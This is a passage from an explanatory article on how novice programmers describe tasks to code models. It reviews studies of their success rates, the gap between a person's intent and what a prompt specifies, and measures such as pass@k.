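# How novices describe programming problems to AI models, and why their prompts leave out what the program needs

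## What happens between a task brief and a working program

A computer program is a list of instructions in a formal language such as Python. For most of the history of computing, a person who wanted one had to learn such a language or find someone who knew it. Large language models have made this less necessary. A language model learns from very large amounts of text, including code, to continue the text it is given. If that text describes a program in ordinary English, the model can continue it by writing the program. A model used this way is called a code model, and the text a person gives it is called a prompt.

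Much of the interest in code models concerns novices, people with no programming training or about one introductory course. They have the most to gain from writing English instead of Python, but they are poorly equipped to notice when the resulting program is wrong. Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024) write in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* that people without training quickly know whether they like a piece of generated art or music, but have great trouble judging a program.

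Vibe coding is making software by prompting and trying the result, with little or no reading of the code. The programmer Andrej Karpathy coined the term in February 2025 for a way of working in which one can "forget that the code even exists". Within weeks, Willison (2025) complained on his blog that people were applying it to all AI-assisted programming. What counts as vibe coding is still unsettled. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), a review of 266 sources, uses a minimum definition that requires only that a person state their intent mainly in natural language and steer a model through further turns. Its stricter definition, which is closer to Karpathy's, adds that the person does little or no line-by-line review and accepts or rejects the program mainly by how it behaves. People who have never learned a programming language can only work in this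 stricter sense.

### From intent to program

A person starts with a task brief, which can be a text, a picture, a set of examples or a personal wish. From the brief they form an intent, which is what they want the program to do, including anything they would insist on if asked. For example, a club secretary who wants duplicate names removed from a membership list may never think about the order of the names, but would still object if the program shuffled them.

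The person then writes a prompt, and the model returns code. The person judges the code by reading it, running it, or trying a few inputs whose answers they know. If the program looks wrong, they can revise the prompt and submit it again, fix the code by hand, or stop.

Failures in this sequence are hard to trace. A bad program may come from a misread brief, a detail the person knew but left out, or a model's error on a clear request. A person who mistakenly accepts a faulty program also never revises the prompt, so researchers can't see what revisions they would have made. Nguyen and colleagues therefore tested every generated program automatically and showed their 120 participants, all of whom had finished one introductory course and no later one, whether it worked. This let them study how people write and revise prompts separately from how they judge programs. It also made the task easier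 than the real one, since novices outside the laboratory aren't told whether a program works.

### What a code model does with a prompt

A code model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything generated so far, and draws one token according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, and higher temperatures give unlikely tokens a better chance. Since every token affects the ones after it, one early draw can change the method the rest of the program uses. The same prompt, submitted twice, may return programs that differ in a variable's name or in what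 they compute.

Users often cannot switch off this randomness. According to *PerfArena* (2026), which compares models by the performance of their code, OpenAI and Anthropic accept only the default temperature for their reasoning models. Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical output, because of hardware effects such as concurrent calculations on graphics processors (*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, 2025).

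Some of the variation is harmless. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) found that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 produced between 6 and 11 distinct versions of the code each time, and every version was correct; only names, organisation and comments changed. The students in Nguyen and colleagues' study had more trouble with Codex, an OpenAI model from 2021. In 107 cases a student submitted an unchanged prompt more than once, and in 86 of these the model returned a different function. One student asked, "if I'm not changing anything, why is that changing?" The models are years apart and the prompts were very different, so the comparison cannot show how much of the greater consistency comes from the model.

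In that study, Codex completed one function at a time. The software sent it the function's name and parameters with the student's description, and the model returned the rest of the function without running it. Many current tools, by contrast, are agents, which run the model in a loop. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) explains this with a minimal example called Ark, whose loop takes 18 lines of code. On each round, Ark sends the model the task and a record of the previous steps. The model requests one tool call, such as listing the files, reading a file, searching for text or running the tests. Ark executes it, adds the output to the record and starts the next round. The loop ends when the model requests "finish" or the rounds run out.

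An agent that runs its code can catch crashes and failed tests that would reach the user in a single completion. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) measured the benefit on 17 demanding engineering calculations. For Claude Opus 5, the estimated chance that three attempts at a task would all succeed rose from 65.9% in a single pass to 77.1% with a simple agent, though the gains varied between models and some results got worse. They also examined 249 runs in which an agent submitted wrong code as finished. In 28.5% of these, the agent's own tests contained the same error as its program.

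Those tasks came with long, exact descriptions, which novices usually don't write. An agent working from a novice's prompt derives both the program and the tests from the same incomplete text. If it guesses wrong about a missing detail, the error can appear in both, and running the code will not expose it.

### The specification gap

Sets of programs can describe a missing detail more exactly. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines a person's intent as the set of all programs that person would accept, written here as $A$. The set can contain many programs because different programs can do the same job, and some differences between programs do not matter to the person. Only that person can judge whether a program belongs to $A$, and someone who cannot read code cannot judge this by inspecting the program.

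Now let $P$ be the set of all programs that fit the prompt. A specification is a statement of what a program must do, used to judge whether the program is correct. The prompt is a loose specification. It is sufficient when $P$ lies entirely inside $A$, so that the person would accept any program that fits the prompt. It is underspecified when $P$ contains some programs the person would accept and some they would reject. If $P$ and $A$ do not overlap, the person has described the wrong task, and adding detail will not help because it only makes $P$ smaller. The specification gap is the difference between the person's intent and what the prompt conveys of it. In an underspecified prompt, it is the part of $P$ outside $A$.

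*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one program returns [1, 2, 3, 4], keeping one copy of each number. Another returns [1, 3, 4], deleting every number that occurs more than once. Both fit the request. A person who wants the second result has written an underspecified prompt, and can resolve this ambiguity by adding that every copy of a repeated number should be removed.

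Leaving a detail out of a prompt only matters if the person cares about that detail. Councilman and colleagues give the example "create a file at /some/path", which does not specify the file's contents, owner or permissions. Someone who would accept any owner does not need to name one.

The notation makes $P$ look more precise than it is. English has no formal semantics, so two careful readers can disagree about whether a program fits a sentence. Councilman and colleagues address this by having the user confirm a formal version of the request, which a computer can check a program against, but most novices work without such help.

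The model also does not draw evenly from $P$. It fills in what the prompt leaves open from patterns in its training data, so conventional readings come up often and unusual ones seldom. The chance of success is the total probability that the model gives to acceptable programs:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \sum_{p \in A} q(p \mid \text{prompt}),$$

where $q(p \mid \text{prompt})$ is the probability of generating program $p$ from that prompt. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that out of 100 programs generated from the duplicates request, 90 keep one copy of each number, 8 delete every repeated number and 2 are faulty. A person who wanted one copy of each succeeds 90% of the time. A person who wanted the repeated numbers gone succeeds 8% of the time, with the same sentence. An underspecified prompt can therefore work nearly always, for a person whose wishes are conventional. A sufficient prompt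 can still fail, because models sometimes produce programs that do not fit the prompt at all.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models' learned conventions make up for requirements missing from a prompt. It covered travel advice, product descriptions and explanations of code, but not writing programs. In 41.1% of cases, a model met a requirement more than 98% of the time even though the prompt omitted it. That share was 70.7% for formatting requirements and 22.9% for requirements that apply only under certain conditions. If the same pattern holds for writing programs, the dangerous details to omit are special cases, such as what the program should do with an empty list or a negative number. Models' default behavior also changed when providers updated them, so an incomplete prompt that worked one month could fail the next.

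Rerunning an underspecified prompt often doesn't reveal that anything is missing, because the resulting programs all behave the same way. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) discusses an exercise that asks for the maximum value in a list of mixed types. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs always returned the largest number of any kind, but the exercise's author had wanted the largest integer. Richter and Papadakis then took short Python exercises whose descriptions other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, and sampled ten programs per exercise from each of three 2025 models. For between 23% and 55% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of flaw, all ten programs behaved the same way and were wrong. A novice who gets the same behaviour after rerunning a prompt therefore learns something about how the model tends to respond,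 but very little about $A$.

### Measuring success

Experimenters cannot inspect $A$ either, so they use test cases in its place. A test case pairs an input with the output the program should give, such as [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] with [1, 3, 4]. A program that passes all of them counts as correct. This is an approximation, because tests cover finitely many inputs and a wrong program can pass them all. The tests also reflect what the researcher had in mind, which the participant may not have understood.

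Nguyen and colleagues use several measures, which can differ widely. For example, a student might solve one problem on the first attempt, another on the second and another on the third, then give up on a fourth problem after four attempts. The student's success rate is 30%, because three of the ten attempts produced a working program. The eventual success rate counts only whether the student had solved each problem by the last attempt, so it is three out of four, or 75%.

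Luck affects both figures, since a model can write a good program from a poor prompt, or the reverse. Pass@1 reduces the effect of luck by sampling. The researcher generates $n$ programs from one prompt, counts the $c$ programs that pass every test case, and uses $c/n$ to estimate the chance that a single program works. Nguyen and colleagues describe generating 200 programs per prompt as accepted practice. Doing this with Codex for more than 2,000 student prompts would have been very expensive, so they used StarCoder, a cheaper open model slightly weaker than the one the students had used.

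Pass@1 belongs to a family of measures. Pass@k estimates the chance that at least one of $k$ programs is correct:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

Hamdi and colleagues give an example with three successes in five trials. Pass@1 is 60%, and pass@3 is 100% because only two trials failed, so any group of three must include a success. But only one of the ten possible groups of three consists entirely of successes, so the chance that all three work is 10%. Pass@3 overstates how well the model serves a novice, who still has to find out which of the three programs is right.

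The eventual success rate can also overstate the quality of students' prompts. A prompt with a pass@1 of 20%, submitted unchanged up to five times, would produce a working program about 67% of the time if the draws were independent ($1 - 0.8^5$). Few students succeeded this way, and Nguyen and colleagues found eight attempts in which rerunning a prompt worked. Still, the eventual success rate depends on a student's persistence as well as the prompt, so pass@1 is the better measure of prompt quality.

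### Why experiments hide the written brief

Researchers who study how people describe a task have to convey it without describing it, because many participants given a written brief just copy it. Nguyen and colleagues point to an earlier study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, in which learners aged 10 to 17 worked from expert descriptions. In that study, 32% of the learners' prompts reproduced the description word for word, and the share of copied submissions reached 49% in the harder categories. Copied prompts reflect the expert's writing rather than the learner's. Even participants who don't copy the brief may borrow a technical term from it that they would not have recalled on their own.

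In *Prompt Problems*, Denny, Luxton-Reilly and colleagues (2023) present exercises that show a task through pictures or examples and ask for a prompt that makes a model solve it. One shows five judges holding up score cards, with the highest and lowest crossed out; the program should average the remaining three. Nguyen and colleagues used tables of inputs and outputs instead. For a function named `exp`, the list [1, 2, 3] with the value 1 gives [1, 2, 3], the list [2, 2, 2] with the value 3 gives [8, 8, 8], and the list [2] with the value 2 gives [4]. The participant has to see that the function raises each number to the power of the given value. Multiplication would also explain the first and last rows, but not the second.

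A participant who infers the wrong task can write a clear, complete prompt for it, and the tests will still score it as a failure of prompting. One student in Denny and colleagues' study wrote a 101-word prompt about the judges' scores, based on a rule that the picture did not contain. Examples can also be ambiguous, since more than one program may reproduce them. Nguyen and colleagues guarded against this by checking that their test cases exercised every line of a correct solution, and by planting small errors in the solution to see whether the tests caught them. They also scored participants only on the examples on the screen, so that nobody failed on a case they had not seen.

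## How often novices get the program they wanted

Much of the controlled evidence starts from a study by Nguyen and colleagues, who recruited 40 students from each of three selective US institutions (Northeastern University, Oberlin College and Wellesley College) between March and July 2023. Each student worked on eight problems from a pool of 48, which the researchers adapted from introductory courses at those institutions. Students described each function from its examples. After seeing the code from Codex and the test results, they could resubmit as often as they liked or move on, but they could not edit the code. Four of the eight problems each had a five-minute limit.

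This set-up favoured the students. They knew this type of problem from their courses, software checked every program for them, and the researchers had confirmed that Codex could solve each problem from a good description. Still, the average student solved only 4.7 of the eight problems. The eventual success rate was 57%, 24% of individual attempts worked, and mean pass@1 was 0.22. Lack of effort does not explain these results, since on 153 occasions a student made three or more attempts at a problem. One student succeeded on the 32nd attempt, and another gave up after 26.

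### Which problems and which students

Success varied with the type of problem. Students eventually solved 74% of the problems about text strings and 73% of those about conditionals, where the program does different things in different cases. They solved 43% of those about dictionaries, which are tables a program uses to look up one value from another, and 33% of those about sorting. Mean pass@1 ranged from 0.33 for conditionals to 0.09 for sorting. Each category had only six problems, and only the difference for sorting was statistically reliable.

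The time limit may have lowered success rates on the sorting and dictionary problems. It cannot be the whole explanation, because students solved 68% of the problems about nested data (such as lists inside lists) under the same limit. Students were also poor judges of difficulty. They most often named nested data as the hardest category and mathematics as the easiest, although they solved only 54% of the mathematics problems.

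About a third of the students had never programmed outside their course, and their prompts had a mean pass@1 of 0.17, against 0.24 for the rest. First-generation college students, those whose parents had not been to college, also averaged 0.17, against 0.23 for the others. The result for first-generation students is weaker, because it is based on 23 people and has a p-value of 0.04. The researchers compared the students on about seven characteristics, so one result at that level could easily be chance. The effect of experience is better supported, because several other studies found something similar.

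Other characteristics made no detectable difference. Students who had taken two or more college mathematics courses did no better than those who had taken fewer. Neither a computing-intensive major nor a private high school helped, and international students did as well as American ones. The language students spoke at home did not matter either, which surprised the researchers, but all three institutions require fluent English, so this result cannot be extended to people still learning English.

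### People who have never programmed

In *Non-Expert Programmers in the Generative AI Future*, Feldman and Anderson (2024) repeated the experiment with 67 undergraduates who had no programming training. They excluded anyone who had taken a course with weekly programming tasks, joined a regular coding or robotics club, or programmed in an internship. They kept Codex and the same web application, but gave a longer tutorial and used only the four untimed categories. Each participant got four problems, one drawn at random from each category.

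The non-programmers solved 1.4 of their four problems on average, while the beginning students in the earlier study solved 2.6 of four in the same categories. Mean pass@1 was 0.088 for the non-programmers and 0.26 for the students. The non-programmers submitted more prompts per problem (3.5, compared with 2.75), so they did not give up sooner. One non-programmer submitted 90 prompts and solved two problems, and another tried 42 times without success.

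Some of the participants' successes were luck. When Feldman and Anderson resampled the prompts that had worked during the session, they produced a correct program only 42% of the time. Three participants solved all four problems with prompts whose average pass@1 was between 0.03 and 0.15, so most of those prompts would probably have failed if run again. The participant with the most reliable prompts averaged 0.29 and solved two problems. All the participants had heard of ChatGPT or GPT-3, but Feldman and Anderson saw no sign that anyone could apply skill with chatbots to this task.

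On one of the 24 problems, `andCount`, the non-programmers did better than the beginners, who had taken a programming course. The function takes a list of strings made up of hyphens and ampersands and returns the number of ampersands. Eleven non-programmers attempted it and ten succeeded on the first try, mostly by asking the model to count the "&" symbols. Their prompts had a mean pass@1 of 0.94, compared with 0.58 for the beginners' prompts. Everyday English has a short, exact phrase for this task but not for most of the others.

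Factors other than what an introductory course teaches could explain part of the difference between the two groups. People who choose such a course differ from people who avoid it, and Feldman and Anderson recruited partly in humanities classrooms. Their participants also worked in a supervised computer room, while the earlier students took part over Zoom. Still, the gap remained large even though the longer tutorial should have narrowed it.

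### The same prompts on other models

A prompt can fail because of how it was written or because of the model. *STUDENTEVAL* (Babe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark that helps researchers separate these causes by comparing models on a fixed set of student prompts. It contains 1,749 prompts for 48 problems. Eighty students from the same three institutions wrote them while working with Codex, each after a single introductory course. Of their 637 first attempts, 187 (29%) succeeded.

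Babe and colleagues then generated 200 programs per prompt with each of five other models. Students' first prompts that had failed with Codex mostly failed with the other models too. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI chat model, produced a correct program from these prompts 11% of the time, and the open model StarCoderBase did so 8% of the time. First prompts that had worked with Codex succeeded 45% of the time with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% with StarCoderBase. Bad luck and quirks of Codex therefore don't explain most of the failures. However, all these models come from the same period and may share weaknesses that later models lack.

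The models' ranking also depended on who wrote the prompts. On HumanEval, a widely used benchmark with prompts written by experts, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 48% and StarCoderBase 30%, but StarCoderBase did better on the students' successful prompts. This may be partly because those prompts were selected for having already worked with Codex, and that selection could favour models resembling it.

The benchmark also shows a weakness in the original experiment. Babe and colleagues gave Codex each function's name and parameters without a description. This produced a correct program about 5% of the time across the 48 problems, but 92.5% of the time for `exp`, the function that raises each number in a list to a power. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, 85% of the students who attempted `exp` solved it, but their descriptions can have contributed very little, because Codex could usually write the function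 from its name and parameters alone.

### Later classroom results

Students in more recent studies succeeded far more often. *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches* (Pădurean, Blake and colleagues, 2026) examines an introductory C course for engineers at the University of Auckland in the second half of 2024. The students solved Prompt Problems by chatting with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Each task appeared as a diagram of inputs and outputs, and students could press a button to run the latest program against the tests.

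The first batch had three fairly easy tasks, such as counting the negative numbers in a list. Of the 920 students who attempted at least one, 887 (96%) solved all three. The second batch had three harder tasks: sorting only a given section of a list, changing every number to 1 in any row or column of a grid where a 1 appeared, and adding two binary numbers. Of the 916 students who attempted at least one of these, 876 solved at least one.

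First prompts still failed often. At least one first prompt failed for 675 students on the easier tasks and for 821 on the harder ones. Pădurean and colleagues analysed about half of the failed first prompts, and doubling their counts suggests that 35% to 55% of students failed at first on any given easy task. Some failures were trivial. One student described the function correctly but did not tell the model to name it `foo`, as the tests required, and fixed this with a short follow-up message. Students who completed the easy batch exchanged about five messages per task with the model, including its replies.

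Among students in the analysed half whose first prompt failed, 75% eventually solved the sorting task in the harder batch, 60% the grid task and 44% the binary addition task. These rates exclude students who succeeded on their first prompt, and they count as failures those who stopped early because one solved task was enough for the marks. Students who met that requirement solved an average of 1.55 of the three tasks. The data do not show how many of the 56% who did not solve binary addition were unable to and how many simply stopped early.

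*Commenting with Copilot* (Giacaman, Terragni and colleagues, 2026) reports an even higher success rate, from four yearly runs of an exercise at the same university between 2023 and 2026. The 1,161 students were in a second-year Java course, so most had more training than the novices in the other studies. They wrote comments in a file, and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, generated code from them. The three assignments were a simple arithmetic class, a bank account and a shopping cart. In the end, 3,458 of 3,483 submissions (99.3%) passed every test.

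The handout showed these students a screenshot of the finished Java code, and the starter file already contained the method names. A student who could read the code only had to put it into English, and some barely did that, since 37% of the comments about returning a value were almost code themselves. The exercise tests whether students can describe a program they can see, which is much easier than describing one that does not exist yet.

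| Study | Participants | Model | What they saw | Conditions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 120 students after one course | Codex | Examples | Paid session; separate prompts; free to give up | 57% of problems solved |
| Feldman and Anderson | 67 students with no training | Codex | Examples | Paid session; separate prompts; free to give up | 1.4 of 4 problems solved |
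| Pădurean and colleagues | 920 students during a first course | GPT-4o mini | Diagrams with examples | Course marks; dialogue | 96% solved all three easier tasks |
| Giacaman and colleagues | 1,161 second-year students | GitHub Copilot, 2023 to 2026 | Screenshot of the finished code | Course marks; comments in a file; no penalty for retries | 99.3% of submissions passed |

Better models are not the only possible explanation for the rise from 57% to 99% in the last column, because nearly everything else changed too. The Auckland students lost marks if they gave up, unlike the students in Nguyen and colleagues' study, and they could spread the work over days. In the chat exercise, they could also correct one detail and keep the rest of the conversation, whereas Codex received each prompt without the earlier attempts. These differences all raise the share of students who eventually succeed,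 even if their first prompts are no better.

The Copilot exercise gives a rough idea of how much the conditions can matter. It first ran in 2023, when Copilot's inline completions came from a model about as capable as Codex, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Only 25 submissions failed in four years. Even if all 25 came from the 2023 class, and that class supplied a quarter of the submissions, about 97% of its submissions passed. So nearly everyone could succeed with a model about as capable as Codex, given more training, marks to earn and a solution to look at.

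Some recent scores are still low. Tran, Marwan and Price (2026), in *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs*, tested 55 engineering students, most of them in their first year and not enrolled in a programming course. Before any teaching, the students scored about 3.7 out of 8 on problems presented only as examples, including partial credit for programs that passed some of the tests. Lack of time probably lowered the score, since they had 15 minutes for all eight problems, while the students in Nguyen and colleagues' study took about 43 minutes over theirs. Here too, students with more programming experience did better, and those one standard deviation above the average solved about 0.56 more problems.

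### Whether better models close the gap

The cleanest test would run prompts that novices have already written on a current model, so that only the model differed. The benchmark by Babe and colleagues is suited to this, and a later version, *StudentEval*, extended the comparison to 12 models. Searches found no published run of these or other novices' prompts on models from 2025 or 2026. One difficulty with such a run is that the benchmark's prompts have been public since 2023, so newer models may have been trained on them.

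Even without that test, we can tell that the model or the software around it caused some of the old failures. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, 5.5% of the prompts led to code with syntax errors, which Python could not run. In most of these cases, the software had cut Codex off before it finished, or Codex had kept writing after the function was complete. Students gave up on the problem in 44 of the cases with syntax errors. Better models and software should remove nearly all such errors, but they were a small part of the total.

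A second kind of failure occurs when the prompt contains the information but words it clumsily. A stronger model may understand such a prompt where Codex could not. Babe and colleagues found some support for this. On the students' prompts, the larger models scored at least roughly twice as high as the smaller ones, compared with about one and a half times as high on HumanEval. If that pattern has continued, novices have gained more from progress in models than the expert benchmarks suggest.

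Missing information is harder to overcome, and *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attributes students' failures more to it than to a lack of technical vocabulary. In one problem from the benchmark, the function `convert` turns numbers into capital letters, with 0 for A and 1 for B, and starts a new word wherever the list contains -1. One student's prompt asked for capital letters and explained how to split the result, and it had a pass@1 of 0.8. Another student's prompt described the numbering and the splitting but never mentioned capitals, and it had a pass@1 of zero. A current model might well work out the rest of that prompt, but it would still have to guess that the letters should be capitals, because a program that returned "abc" would also fit the description.

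As with the request to remove duplicates, a model can often guess correctly when the person wants something conventional, which is often the case in introductory exercises. Applications that people want for their own use involve many more details, so the person is more likely to want something unusual in at least one of them.

### Whole applications

The best measurements for whole applications come from Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*. They asked 100 students in Zurich to make small web applications with Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025. All had completed an introductory computer science course and had programmed with language models before, and about half were studying engineering or technology. They were therefore better prepared than the general public, and some had more training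 than a novice as defined here.

The students worked against a timer and never saw any code. One task was to reproduce a sample application, and another was to add features to one. Another task used a small application with deliberately obscure labels, so that students could not just ask for "a meal planner" and let the model supply the usual features. Students could try out the samples as much as they liked, and the software alerted them if they had missed a feature. They had explored every feature before making 297 of the 300 submissions.

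A grader who did not know whose work they were rating scored each core feature on a four-point scale, from "not acceptable" to "exceeds expectations". The researchers converted these ratings to a score between 0 and 1, which reflects the quality of the features, not the share of applications that worked. The average was 0.45, the best student reached 0.83, and task averages ranged from 0.34 to 0.55. If the four grades are evenly spaced, an average of 0.45 falls between "below expectations" and "meets expectations".

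Thorgeirsson and colleagues had built the sample applications with the same tool the students used, to make sure it could produce them. The students' shortfall must therefore have come from how they described the applications, what they failed to notice when testing them, or the limited time. The study can't separate these causes.

Training was again associated with better results. Scores on a test of computer science knowledge correlated with the quality of the applications at 0.39, and at 0.28 after controlling for general reasoning ability, even though students could not use their knowledge to read or repair the code. Students who said they used language models more often did somewhat worse, with a correlation of -0.26. Thorgeirsson and colleagues had not planned this last analysis in advance, and it cannot show that heavy use does harm. It is consistent with Feldman and Anderson, who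 found no one who had picked up the skill from chatbots.

Newer models can still get a program wrong when it has to change over several requests. In a preliminary study, *FlowCheck* (2026) tested three systems, including Claude Opus 4.7, by giving them a fixed series of researcher-written prompts to build four applications. After the first version, each system had to add a feature, reorganise the code and then alter a feature. The study checked the results against expectations written beforehand and found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every application and every system. No novices took part, so the study does not give a success rate for them. But novices make a similar series of requests whenever they keep improving an application, usually without a written list to check the results against.

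Accounts from outside the laboratory are much more positive. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of blog posts, videos and similar material, sorted 132 descriptions of what vibe coding was like. In 64% of them, people reported quick success, often calling the process magical. In another 13%, they struggled repeatedly with prompts, and 11% ended in a breakdown or an abandoned project. The descriptions came from experienced developers as well as beginners, and the percentages don't measure how many projects succeed. People are more likely to write about an application that works than about one they abandoned, and they may not notice when one they made is faulty.

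In a literature review by Siddeeq and colleagues, 78% of the 144 relevant sources present vibe coding as something for novices or non-programmers. But the researchers draw no conclusion about whether novices and experts get different results, because they recorded only which audience each source addresses and did not compare the groups. They also found too little evidence to tell which kinds of task vibe coding suits best.

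Novices do sometimes get the program they wanted. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a professor of primary education, not a programmer, who wanted an application for her work and got one. She helped draw up a specification document, gave it to Google's tool, tested the result and had the errors corrected, some of them significant. She worked in Romanian, so English was not a requirement. But she was already a skilled user of software and AI tools, she co-wrote the paper, and a written specification is more preparation than most novices do.

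Gama, Calegario and colleagues (2025), in *Can you feel the vibes?*, studied a larger group of 31 undergraduates at a one-day event in Brazil. The students formed nine teams, four of which mixed computing students with students of subjects such as film, design and literature. They had about an hour to settle on an idea and five hours to build it. The teams delivered working demonstrations without asking the mentors for technical help, though code quality was uneven and some code needed rework. Because beginners and experienced programmers worked in the same teams, the results don't show what the beginners would have managed alone.

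Unlike the students in Zurich, the teams also chose their own projects and could drop a planned feature if their application came out without it. Much everyday vibe coding allows the same freedom. A person with a loose idea may be happy with whatever the model returns, in which case they have partly decided what they wanted after seeing the program. Someone who needs a payroll calculation or a booking system has much less room to adjust, so the laboratory scores are probably a better guide to how often they get what they want.

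## Working out what the brief requires

Before describing a program, a person has to work out what it should do, and a short brief usually leaves more of this open than it seems to. For example, "remove duplicates" can mean removing every number that appears more than once, which turns [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] into [1, 3, 4], or keeping one copy of each number. Someone who wants one copy of each still has to choose which copy to keep. Keeping the first copy of 2 gives [1, 2, 3, 4], and keeping the last gives [1, 3, 2, 4].

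Even a formal statement can leave decisions open. For the second reading, in which numbers that repeat are removed entirely, Lahiri gives a condition that a computer can check. The result must contain every number that occurs exactly once in the original list, and no other numbers. This rules out [1, 2, 3, 4], as intended. But it accepts [4, 3, 1], which reverses the order, and [1, 1, 3, 4], because the condition doesn't limit how often a number may appear in the result.

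### The decisions a brief leaves open

Pawagi and Kumar (2024), in *Probeable Problems for Beginner-level Programming-with-AI Contests*, sort the details missing from programming tasks into four types: definitions of terms, behaviour on certain inputs, the type of result, and rules for breaking ties. They based these types on their own failures to write complete assignments and call the scheme ad hoc. The table below applies a longer list of types to the club secretary's request to remove duplicate names from a membership list.

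| Decision | What the secretary has to settle |
|---|---|
| Definitions | Whether "Ann Lee" and "ann lee" are the same name, and whether two members who share a name are duplicates |
| Inputs | Whether the list holds only names, or also addresses and payment dates |
| Outputs | Whether the program shows the new list, saves it, or also reports which names it removed |
| Edge cases | What happens if the list is empty or every name is a duplicate |
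| Order | Whether the remaining names keep their order or appear alphabetically |
| Ties | Which entry to keep when one person appears twice with different addresses |
| Errors | Whether an unreadable line stops the program or the program skips it |
| What must stay unchanged | Whether the original file must survive, and whether the program may alter spellings |

If each row had only two possible answers and every combination made sense, the one-line request would cover 256 different programs. The secretary won't care about many of the differences and can leave those to the model. But if two members are both called Ann Lee, a program that compares only names will delete someone who has paid.

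Familiar words make such decisions easy to overlook. Pawagi and Kumar demonstrated this to a room of computer science students with the word "palindrome", which normally means a string of letters that reads the same backwards. Their hidden definition also ignored spaces and capitals, so "race car" and "Racecar" both counted. When asked for inputs to test, the students first suggested a single letter and the empty string, which the usual definition already covers. Someone suggested "Racecar" only after a pause.

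Grammar can also hide gaps in a brief. "The integer that appears least often" sounds complete, but "the" implies that only one integer qualifies. A brief can also cover one group of inputs and omit a closely related one. One of Pawagi and Kumar's tasks requires the numbers smaller than a given number to come before the larger ones, but doesn't mention numbers equal to it. Readers who concentrate on the brief's explicit wording are likely to miss such gaps. Ginat's *The Novice Programmers' Syndrome of Design-by-Keyword* similarly found that novices writing their own code tended to build solutions around explicit keywords in the task and miss implicit cues, which sometimes made their programs wrong or inefficient.

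### Why people miss them

In *Natural language programming*, Miller (1981) studied how 14 college students unfamiliar with computers described procedures in English. The students imagined they were clerks in a personnel office with three files, covering pay, personal details and jobs. For each of six requests, they wrote instructions that another person could follow. A simple request was to list everyone who earned more than $8 an hour and was over 50. The hardest, which required all three files, was to list both technicians earning at least $6 an hour and unmarried employees earning less than $6.

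Miller counted the necessary actions that the 14 students left out. Together they made one omission on each of the two easiest requests, 13 on a request that combined two differently organised files, and 54 on the hardest. Many of those 54 involved moving between files. The job file was in order of employee number, so a clerk who had only a name needed to look up the number first, and students often forgot this. They made 17 omissions in the instructions for calculating wages, even though the task was clear. Some never mentioned finding the hourly rate, and some left out multiplying it by the hours worked. Miller thought they saw the calculation as a single act that needed no explanation.

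The students had told him that the problems were straightforward and needed little explaining. They began typing almost at once and changed very little afterwards. When they included a condition, they wrote what to do if it held but never what to do otherwise. Nobody described how to handle exceptions.

People can often follow such instructions anyway. Miller showed about two dozen other people two steps from one student's answer: see whether a person's age is over 50, and write the name on a list. When he asked what they would do if the person was not over 50, almost everyone said that of course they would go on to the next person, because that is what one always does. Current code models can usually fill in steps like this too, so many of the omissions Miller counted would probably do no harm today. But two sensible clerks could disagree about whether an employee on unpaid leave belongs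 on the list, because shared experience doesn't settle it.

Miller also noticed that programs tend to put the conditions first and the main action inside them, while instructions in English usually begin with the main action and add the conditions afterwards. In an example he made up, the instructions begin with packing large red decorations twelve to a box, and limit this to unbroken ones only in the last line. Someone who writes this way can stop before adding the conditions and still have instructions that seem complete.

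*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why language models make this step harder than ordinary software does. The "gulf of envisioning" is the distance between a person's first intentions and a prompt that anticipates what the model can do with them. The paper divides it into three gaps. In the capability gap, the person can't turn the goal into a procedure for the model to follow. In the instruction gap, they can't find wording that conveys what they want. In the intentionality gap, their idea of the result is too vague for them to judge what the model returns.

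Ordinary software makes some of these decisions visible. In Excel, for instance, the command for removing duplicates opens a box where the user selects which columns to compare, while an empty prompt box shows no such options. Doing a task also reminds people of steps they would otherwise forget to mention, and they lose those reminders when they delegate it. Subramonyam and colleagues use the example of explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich without making one. A secretary who cleaned the membership list by hand would come to the second Ann Lee, see a different address, and have to decide what to do, but one who hands the job to a model may never see that entry.

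This account is a theory that Subramonyam and colleagues developed from earlier psychology and an analysis of existing tools, mostly with writing tasks in mind. They did not test it on novices making programs. The difficulty has persisted with newer models, though, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still describes bridging the gulf as a core challenge.

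Programming experience doesn't remove the problem either. In *Interactions with Prompt Problems*, Prather, Denny and colleagues (2024) gave 36 computer science graduate students a programming task as a picture and asked them to get a solution from ChatGPT. Fifteen students shared their logs, and many of their first prompts were too vague to get a solution.

### Misunderstood, undecided or unsaid

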